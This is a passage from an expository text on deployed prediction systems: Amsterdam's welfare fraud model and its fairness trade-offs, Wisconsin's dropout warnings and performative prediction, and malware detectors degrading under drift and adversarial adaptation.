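Under the cost formula from the bank example, a risk threshold of 56% suits a city that considers a needless investigation slightly worse than a missed case. A threshold of 9% implies that a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which Amsterdam is unlikely to have intended. The city would have had to raise its score threshold to about 0.94 to flag only applications with a risk of at least 56%.

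The 9% is an illustration, because it uses the 7% rate at which caseworkers flagged people, and nobody knows how many applications actually needed investigation. A council of welfare recipients and their representatives estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent, which would make the corrected risk about 4%. The calculation also assumes that harmless applications in the training data looked like harmless applications in general. Those in the training data probably looked more suspicious, since a caseworker had singled them out.

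In Amsterdam, scores that were too high meant more investigations. Rotterdam was less exposed to this problem because it referred a fixed share of people. If all its scores were too high, the top tenth would still contain the same people.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

Before using the model for real decisions, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff checked the results, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version. The last row is calculated from the others.

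| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Needed investigation, according to staff | 47% | 60% |

All four rows describe the same decisions. The first three suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but the fourth suggests that it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

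They conflict because the two groups have different rates in the last row. If s is sensitivity, the model correctly flags a share πs of a group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so

share of the group wrongly flagged = πs × (1 − PPV) / PPV

If the model had the same sensitivity and PPV in both groups, the share of people wrongly flagged would still be over a quarter higher in the non-Dutch group, because its π is higher. To make those shares equal, the city would have to accept a sensitivity or PPV that differs between the groups. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have the same π or the model makes no false alarms.

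Amsterdam chose to equalise the percentage of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it reasoned that every group should bear the same burden of needless investigations. That choice is defensible, but it is political and can't be derived from the data. The city admitted that its labels were partly subjective, so some of the gap between 47% and 60% in the last row may come from the people who did the labelling.

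Caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, while the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. Selective labels could explain the reversal. If caseworkers refer Dutch applicants on weaker evidence, more of those investigations find nothing, and a model trained on the results learns to associate features common among Dutch applicants with lower risk. Neither the city nor the journalists tested this explanation.

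### Reweighting the training data

The city then tried to remove the bias against applicants with a non-Western nationality by reweighting, which changes how much each training example counts. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula. For a group S and a label C,

weight = P(S) × P(C) / P(S and C)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is. Suppose there are 1,000 past investigations:

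| | Needed investigation | Did not need it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western nationality | 240 cases, weight 0.87 | 160 cases, weight 1.20 |
| Western nationality | 280 cases, weight 1.11 | 320 cases, weight 0.90 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 47% of the Western ones needed investigation. After weighting, the share was 52% for both, so the model is less likely to use features associated with nationality as signs of risk.

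On the earlier applications, the first model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as other people. After reweighting, the two groups were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap between full-time parents, who had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and others also grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

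Ionescu and colleagues measured this kind of side effect in 3,000 simulated datasets. When a minority had a higher true rate of the outcome, reweighting increased the share of the minority's true cases that went undetected by 6 percentage points. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from these extra misses rather than from better results for the majority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it didn't reveal the problem. A missed case in medicine leaves a patient untreated, but in a fraud check it spares someone an investigation, so a city may want this shift. The simulations also assumed correct labels, which Amsterdam didn't have.

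### The 2023 pilot

Amsterdam tested the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023, this time with real consequences. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

The gender bias reversed only in the pilot, so excessive reweighting can't be the whole explanation. The city had reweighted by nationality, not gender, and in the earlier test men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged after the reweighting. The applicants may have changed, or staff may have judged them differently, and some of the reversal may have been chance.

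Whether chance could explain the gap depends on numbers that the published accounts don't include. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged and 80 men, a difference of 18. Chance alone typically moves such a difference by about 13, so this would be weak evidence of bias. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 35 and chance would typically move it by about 17, so it would be harder to attribute to chance.

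The accounts also differ on the model's accuracy. Lighthouse Reports found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more detailed and uses counts supplied by the city, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it ran the journalists' tests. Lighthouse Reports also says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there are no caseworker results from the same months to compare it with.

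A threshold that was too low would explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised it. But a higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias, because any group that the model ranked too high would have kept its place in the ranking.

### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the project's manager, Paul de Koning, would have liked about 12 more months of testing but accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate.

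Some critics would have objected to a more accurate model too. In March 2022, the welfare recipients' council called for an end to the project, arguing that finding so few fraudulent applications did not justify processing so much personal data. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that correcting for one characteristic could leave bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women. He also argued that officials should not judge people by statistics about others' past behaviour.

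When Rotterdam suspended its model, it went back to choosing people at random, which gives everyone the same chance of being investigated. When Amsterdam stopped using its model, Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers. The city had found in its own analysis that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. According to figures from a city adviser, more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the model was also a decision to keep a biased process.

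This is a fair criticism of the decision, but it isn't an argument for the model, which in the pilot was more likely to wrongly flag the same two groups. Smart Check did make the caseworkers' bias visible, because the city had to measure their decisions to compare them with the model's. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

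## Wisconsin's school dropout warnings

A school's dropout warning, unlike a welfare fraud score, can change the outcome it predicts. If the warning works, the student graduates and the prediction turns out wrong.

Wisconsin issued dropout warnings from 2012 to 2023 through its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). About 90% of the state's students finish high school on time, but the gaps between groups are among the widest in the country. In 2019–20, the on-time graduation rate was over 94% for White students and 75% for Black students.

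### From school records to a risk label

DEWS estimated the chance that a student would graduate within four years of entering high school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 40 inputs to the system. They include attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores, but also race, gender, family income and facts about the student's school, such as its average test results.

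Every year the state trained a new set of decision-tree models for each grade. The models could learn only from students old enough to have graduated, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Even with annual retraining, the newest examples were five years old. The inputs could also be out of date. When the pandemic cancelled the 2020 exams, the state used sixth-grade exam results to score that autumn's eighth-graders.

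The score ran from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student was labeled high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, and low risk if the score minus the margin was above it. Everyone in between was labeled moderate risk. With a margin of 3, a score of 74 meant high risk, 77 moderate and 82 low. About 11% of students got the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one.

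School staff logged in to a state website to see the labels, and about two-thirds of districts did so at least once a year. Small rural districts used the site less, probably because their teachers already knew the students. Counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

The state recommended starting with the high-risk group but let each school decide how to respond. It suggested, for example, an attendance programme for high-risk students who were often absent. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did with the scores.

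### Accurate ranking, inaccurate probabilities

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade predictions with what happened to about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 predicted in an early paper on the system, but still high enough to usefully rank students by risk four years before their expected graduation.

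The predicted probabilities of graduation were much too low. White students with a score of around 35 graduated about 80% of the time. Non-White students with a score close to 60 graduated at the same rate, so their scores were more accurate. But a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although these two groups were equally likely to drop out. Better calibration for a disadvantaged group can therefore give that group lower priority if everyone else's scores are too low.

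### What the high-risk label changed

Comparing high-risk students with everyone else can't show whether the label helped, because they were more likely to drop out in the first place. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design instead. A student just below the cut-off and one just above it have almost the same prospects, but only one gets the high-risk label. The effect of the label is then

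effect = graduation rate just below the cut-off − graduation rate just above it

The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at that point. They included only districts that logged in at least once a year.

| Change of label | Distance from cut-off | Students | Effect on graduation, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
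|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | Up to 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 | −4 to +15.5 |
| Moderate to high | Up to 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate to high | Up to 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |
| Low to moderate | Up to 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The main estimate, 4.8 points, would be a large benefit for something as simple as a label. It is about the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But every interval includes zero, and the estimate halves when the comparison includes students up to 2 points from the cut-off. The data are compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

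To narrow the main interval to 2 points either side, the study would have needed about 12 times as many students near the cut-off. Its 1,888 students came from four year groups, so reaching that number would take more than 40 year groups.

The design also measures only the effect of the label, not of the whole system. A counsellor who reads the scores and ignores the labels will treat students who score 75 and 76 alike, so this comparison cannot detect any help that results. The estimate does not apply to students with very low scores, who may need a different kind of help.

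Randomised trials of similar systems have found little benefit. In a 2014 trial run by the US Department of Education, about half of 73 schools adopted a warning system. After a year, they had slightly less chronic absence than the other schools, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. A later trial in 41 schools had similar results over two years. Both trials were too short to measure effects on graduation.

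In 2023 the news organisation The Markup published an investigation that called the system racially inequitable. Its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a critic who said labelling students high risk was "not even giving them a chance". The state's spokesperson replied that the analysis wasn't racist but "math that reflects our systems". That October the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores while it considered other tools, and told districts to use local data.

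### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed a score for each student. They trained one model on every input and another only on facts about schools and districts, plus census data such as local income. For each model, they then took the 11% of about 40,000 test students with the highest predicted risk. In the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen by school and district.

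They argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose tutoring raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 points, unless that chance is already close to 100%. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so 11% is 7,150 students. Tutoring them would produce about 358 extra graduates, whichever model was used to choose them.

This conclusion depends on tutoring adding the same number of percentage points to every student's chance of graduating. If tutoring instead prevents one in eight dropouts, the individual list yields about 349 extra graduates and the school list 286, so individual data would be worth having. But the students on the school list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. Nobody can say which list is better without knowing how well tutoring works for different students.

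By choosing whole schools, the state avoids the need for personal records and can pay for things that no individual student can receive, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. The main drawback is that the school list misses struggling students in good schools. The researchers warn that the result may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

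### When predictions change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank thinks a borrower is risky and charges a high interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. A successful dropout warning is self-defeating, because it leads to help that keeps the student in school. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in a survey that some traffic forecasts are also self-defeating, because drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it.

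Ordinary training assumes a fixed data distribution D. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the parameters θ of the model in use, so it becomes D(θ). The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

Retraining finds the model, θₜ₊₁, that performs best on the data produced by the current model, θₜ. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

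Suppose a school has many similar students and a model with one parameter, θ, which is the predicted dropout risk for all of them. The school provides more tutoring when θ is higher, so the actual dropout rate is

p(θ) = 0.40 − 0.5θ

With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for any set of data is the observed dropout rate. Retraining therefore gives

θₜ₊₁ = 0.40 − 0.5θₜ

The first model learns from years without tutoring and predicts that 40% of students will drop out. The school responds with a lot of tutoring, and only 20% drop out. The second model predicts 20%, the school cuts back, and 30% drop out. The next predictions are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and later ones settle at 0.40 / 1.5, or 26.7%. At that point the prediction is correct even though the school acts on it. Because of Wisconsin's delay in labels, each round would take at least four years.

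Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the furthest the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature of the loss, γ, measures how precisely the data determine the best parameters. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the school example, ε is 0.5 and squared error has γ = β = 2, so the distance halves each time.

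A threshold can break this condition. Suppose the school tutors everyone if the predicted risk is above 30% and nobody otherwise. Suppose also that the dropout rate is 10% with tutoring and 40% without. If the model predicts 40%, the school tutors everyone and 10% drop out. The retrained model then predicts 10%, the school stops tutoring, and 40% drop out. The predictions alternate forever because no prediction matches the outcome it causes.

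Economists were arguing about this problem by 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasts could not be reliable because people would react to them. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both between 0 and 1, an unbroken curve must meet the line where the two are equal. The tutoring threshold breaks the curve at the point where it would have met that line.

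Students' scores vary in real schools, so a small change in the model moves only a few students across a threshold. That makes endless alternation less likely, but strong reactions can still prevent retraining from settling. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated this with credit data, letting applicants adjust some of their details to improve their scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and diverged when they were large.

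A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk. In the first school example, the model with the lowest risk predicts a dropout rate of 32.5%, but only 23.75% of students then drop out. Predicting too high a rate lowers the risk because it leads to more tutoring and so fewer dropouts, and a rarer outcome is easier to predict. This happens to benefit the students, but performative risk measures prediction errors, not dropouts. A model that caused every student to drop out, and correctly predicted it, would have a performative risk of zero.

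Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of improving predictions "steering" and the first "learning". Calibration doesn't rule out bad steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can be calibrated to the outcomes they cause, even within many overlapping groups, and still have the highest possible performative risk.

### A harmful rule that still looks accurate

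In medicine, a self-fulfilling prediction can cause deaths without lowering a model's AUC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, and decides to treat only those predicted to live longest. The model is trained on past patients, all of whom had radiotherapy, and it predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

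With invented numbers for 1,000 patients, the harm looks like this:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Six-month survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Survival predicted by the model | 70% | 50% |
| Who gets radiotherapy under the new rule | All | None |
| Six-month survival under the new rule | 70% | 30% |

Deaths within six months rise from 400 to 500, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with the lower score now do even worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

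A calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which 30% survive. Retraining, the usual response to poor calibration, would make things worse here. The new model would predict 30%, the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 30% would survive. The rule would then be stable, well calibrated and just as harmful. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data they produce never contradict them.

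Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model stays calibrated after a hospital starts using it, the model has not changed outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the same reasoning applies. If better treatment changes a group's survival, the old prediction for that group becomes wrong.

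A useful model can therefore look as if it is failing. Suppose a hospital starts giving a preventive drug to patients with a high risk of heart attack, and the drug works. The heart attack rates of high-risk and low-risk patients move closer together, so the AUC falls, and someone may propose switching the model off.

Even if the warnings helped some students graduate, that probably doesn't explain why the AUC in Wisconsin was 0.80 and not 0.86. With the graduation rates above, raising every high-risk student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would lower the AUC of the three labels by only about 0.02.

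The most reliable test is to choose at random which doctors or schools see the predictions, then compare outcomes for their patients or students. Developers can also build a model that predicts the outcome with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would estimate a gain of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, so the hospital would treat the right patients. But building it requires data on comparable patients who did not get the treatment, and this hospital had none.

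### Should predictions decide?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticize systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. Their best-known example is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that such systems should count as illegitimate by default, unless the developer can show how a particular one avoids a set of recurring flaws.

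There are seven of these flaws. An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. The outcome in the data may not be the one that matters, the training data may not match the people the system judges, and life outcomes may be too hard to predict. Accuracy may differ between groups, people may be unable to contest a decision, and they may change their behaviour to influence the prediction. The 2024 version of the paper draws on a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages. Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems fail "on their own terms", meaning that they don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their sellers promise.

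In 2015, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some policy decisions need only a good forecast. For example, a person can decide whether to carry an umbrella by knowing whether it will rain, without knowing how to stop the rain. A later study applied this idea to bail in New York City. Its simulations suggested that releasing defendants by predicted risk could reduce missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, although the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

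Both sides accept that predictions and decisions are different, but they disagree about how often a decision is like carrying an umbrella, where the effect of acting is known and only the forecast is uncertain. Bail comes fairly close because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, though that doesn't tell us how jail affects the defendant's job and family. Dropout prevention is much less like this. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that predicting a student's results does not improve them unless somebody acts, and Wisconsin did not know which actions worked.

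Wisconsin's results support the first of the seven objections, but not the claim that life outcomes are too hard to predict. DEWS ranked students well, largely because dropout was concentrated in a few poor districts. Whether to presume against such systems also depends on what would replace them. A counsellor without a score still has to guess which students need help, and those guesses can be biased too, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers. It seems fair to ask the developer to prove that people do better with the model than without it.

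Some critics think the mathematics of stable models addresses the wrong problem. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that influence on the world is a basic condition of applied machine learning, and that institutions should respond with continuous engagement rather than search for an equilibrium. The radiotherapy example supports the warning about equilibrium, because retraining there leads directly to a stable rule that harms patients. But engagement alone would not have revealed the unnecessary deaths. The hospital would also have had to compare these patients' survival with that of similar patients who still received radiotherapy.

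## Malware detectors and opponents who adapt

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance by stealing passwords. A malware detector is a classifier that labels programs as malicious or harmless, and the same frozen version may run on millions of devices. Unlike students, who gain nothing by making a dropout warning wrong, malware authors profit only when a detector makes a mistake.

Because a fixed detector will give the same program the same verdict tomorrow as today, an opponent with a copy can submit a program, read the verdict, change the program and try again. The company that made the detector may never see the failed attempts.

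Even an accurate detector does badly against this kind of search. Take one that catches 95% of new malicious programs, and an author who makes 50 versions of a program. If the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

The author would then release only that version, so the detector would miss nearly every copy that people received, even though its test result of 95% was correct. The real chance of finding a version that the detector misses is probably lower, because versions of one program resemble each other, but an author can also make more than 50 versions.

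Malware authors respond to the classifier itself and keep the changes that make it fail, whereas hairstyles in the yearbook portraits changed for reasons unrelated to any classifier. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) describes deliberate evasion as an artificial worst case of concept drift. Defenders retrain, and malware authors adapt again. *Exposing the Limitations of Machine Learning for Malware Detection Under Concept Drift* (Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) calls this an arms race and puts the number of new malware samples at 1.5 million a day.

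### Why published scores were too high

By 2018, researchers had published F1 scores as high as 0.99, out of a possible 1, for Android malware detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues retested three of these detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. The first, Drebin, adds up weighted features such as the permissions an app requests. The second, MaMaDroid, models how an app's functions call one another. The third is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

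Earlier studies had mostly split their data into training and test sets at random. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split puts some members of almost every family in the training set. But a detector in use keeps facing families that did not exist when it was trained. On random splits, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. They scored 0.58 and 0.32 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

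Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, or a detector may learn to separate old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use, which they estimated at about 10% for Android.

Breaking the last rule can greatly change a score. One version of MaMaDroid scored 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malware, and 0.96 when 90% were. It caught the same share of malware in both tests, but the second had few harmless apps that it could wrongly flag.

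To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, then

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ ½ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give the same result, so AUT measures the average level rather than the speed of decay.

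Over 24 months, the neural network had an AUT of 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, although MaMaDroid had the best published score of the three. Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months, so the best choice depends on how long a company expects to leave the detector unchanged.

In an extended edition of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) added apps from 2017 and 2018. Over four years, the AUT was about 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for the neural network, so the network no longer led. They found less decay with other file types. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for malicious PDF files had 0.97, though over only ten weeks.

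Following the three rules doesn't guarantee a reliable score. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, ran five detectors on two Android datasets that both met the rules and covered the same years. All five scored higher on the dataset that counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs had flagged it. The other dataset required four. Malware that 15 programs recognise is probably easier to detect.

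The choice of date can also distort the results. The five detectors looked stable in 2017 and 2018 when Chow and colleagues sorted apps by the creation date inside the file, but all five declined when they used the date each app appeared in a market. Pendlebury and colleagues had used creation dates, so their study may have understated the decay.

### Twelve years of malware

Newer benchmarks cover longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, used 858,859 apps from the same years, and Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared 30 Windows detectors. These are the F1 scores of gradient-boosted trees that examine a program without running it:

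| Study | Training data | Same period or soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 0.59 in 2016–2017, 0.47 in 2018–2025 |
| Kamol and colleagues | 2013 | 0.92 | 0.40 in 2016–2017, 0.36 in 2018–2025 |
| Ponte and colleagues | Up to 2017 | 0.99 | 0.78 in 2019–2022 |

F1 exaggerates some of the changes in the first row. It fell steeply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, probably in part because Haque and colleagues had found little malware dating from 2017 or from 2023 onwards. The share of malware that the detector missed, which doesn't have this problem, rose from under 2% to 51% in 2016–2017 and 64% in 2018–2025. The share of harmless apps that set off an alarm fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A company that watched only the number of alarms might have concluded that malware had become less common.

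Haque and colleagues suggest that false alarms stayed rare because harmless apps changed little. A year later, Kamol and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, measured more change in harmless apps than in malware. Both results make sense if the detector mainly responds to signs of old malware, because a new program without those signs will pass, harmful or not.

In the second row, the detector's ranking degraded less than its decisions. Its AUC was still 0.84 in 2018–2025, down from 0.98. As with Upstart's loans, moving the threshold could have recovered some of the lost performance, but choosing the new threshold would have required recent labels.

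The Windows detectors' performance declined at very different rates. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the boosted trees, which used features designed by security experts, both started at 0.99, but MalConv fell to 0.52. Ponte and colleagues took the later files from a different collection, so part of each detector's decline may reflect the source of the files rather than their date. The comparison between detectors is still fair because all of them were tested on the same files.

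None of these benchmarks shows how much of the decay comes from deliberate evasion. New malware also differs from old malware because Android changes and criminals find new ways to make money. *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset of 3.2 million files, includes a separate set of evasive malware, which should make evasion easier to study.

Two systems from 2026 appear to avoid most of the decline. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that classify apps without training on past malware. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.84 over the same years for a similar system. But the language models behind such agents were probably trained after 2021, and their training data may have included information about this malware, which would make the test unfair. The agents in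 *Moirae* also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, because some programs do nothing harmful during a test run.

### When changing is worth the cost

People who aren't criminals also adapt to classifiers. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Moritz Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a classifier. Contestant, who knows what it is, then changes their features from x to x′ if

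gain from the better decision > c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of the change.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true score is at least 60. A loan is worth $1,050 to each applicant, and raising the score by a point costs $100 without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Applicants will therefore add up to ten points if that gets them a loan. If the bank sets the threshold at 60, people with true scores from 50 to 59 will raise their scores to 60 and get loans.

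The bank can respond by raising the threshold to 70. Now only people with true scores of 60 or more, the ones the bank wanted to lend to, can reach the threshold. But qualified applicants with true scores from 60 to 69 have to spend between $100 and $1,000 to look better than they are, an average of $550 if their scores are evenly spread. Those who are too honest to change their score don't get a loan.

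The problem gets worse when some applicants pay more than others to raise their scores, because the threshold then partly selects for those who can do so cheaply. An applicant with a true score of 62 who pays $200 a point can add only five points, so the bank refuses a good borrower. Another with a true score of 50 who pays $50 a point can add 20 and gets the loan.

With one score and one price per point, Jury can easily work out the best threshold. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, finding a classifier close to the best is NP-hard, even if Jury knows the right answer for every person. NP-hard means no known method is fast on every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for the more modest goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve.

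### A field experiment in Kenya

Some lenders in Kenya judge people without a credit history by how they use their phones, and borrowers who know the rule can change their habits. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested a practical way to deal with this. They paid smartphone users according to their phone use, which let them estimate how hard each habit was to change, and then trained rules that took this difficulty into account. When people could see how the decisions were made, these rules did better than ordinary ones.

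A simple version shows why costs matter. If each extra unit of a habit earns a person w dollars, and a change of m units costs ½cm², the most profitable change is

m = w / c

If c were the same for everyone, the lender could subtract w / c from each person's total and recover the total before manipulation. But when w is 2, someone with c = 1 adds two units and someone with c = 4 adds half a unit, a gap of 1.5 units that is unrelated to their ability to repay. Halving w halves the gap, but the lender then makes less use of the real information in the habit. A rule designed to account for manipulation therefore gives less weight to habits that some people can change easily.

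This approach lets a lender publish its rule, which a bank that relies on secrecy can't do. It also requires good estimates of how hard it is for people to adapt, and this can change as they find easier ways to do it. These estimates would be much harder to get for malware, because malware writers don't take part in experiments.

### What the defences cost

Pendlebury and colleagues compared several defences on Drebin over two years. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, and the working days below are based on that rate.

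| Defence | Apps to check by hand | Working days | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the detector unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Label the most uncertain 1% each month and retrain | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| Label the most uncertain 10% each month and retrain | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 |
| Label every app and retrain monthly | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |
| Abstain on doubtful apps | 10,283 | 129 | 0.72 |

Labelling everything would take more than two years (730 days), but nine days of work brings more than half of the improvement.

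A detector that abstains quarantines doubtful apps until a person has checked them. This took 14 times as much checking as the labelling option that needed the least, for about the same AUT. Abstaining can also make a detector worse. MaMaDroid's AUT fell from 0.32 to 0.28 when it abstained on 3,595 apps. Over the four years that Kan and colleagues studied, abstaining raised Drebin's AUT only from 0.50 to 0.54, with 29,391 apps in quarantine. The detector's method of identifying doubtful apps becomes outdated along with the rest of the model.

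Labelling the most uncertain cases has a similar weakness, because it can work worse than labelling random cases when few labels are available. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) tested it on Windows files in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*. A detector that was never retrained averaged an F1 of 0.66, and one retrained with every label averaged 0.91. With 10% of the labels, choosing the most uncertain files gave 0.90 and choosing at random gave 0.87. With 1% of the labels, choosing the most uncertain files gave only 0.68, while choosing at random gave 0.77.

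A small batch of doubtful files may not be representative. More seriously, files that the detector confidently classifies as harmless never enter the queue, and these are the kind an opponent is looking for. A company should therefore use some of its labels on a random sample, like the control group of payments that fraud teams use.

Letting the detector label new training files itself takes almost no effort, but Minnei and colleagues found that it lowered the F1 score to between 0.55 and 0.61. The detector was being trained on its own wrong labels as if they were correct.

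The retraining method matters as well as the number of labels. Kamol and colleagues gave two published methods 400 labels a month, about five days' work. On apps from 2018 to 2025, one reached an F1 of 0.71 and the other 0.21.

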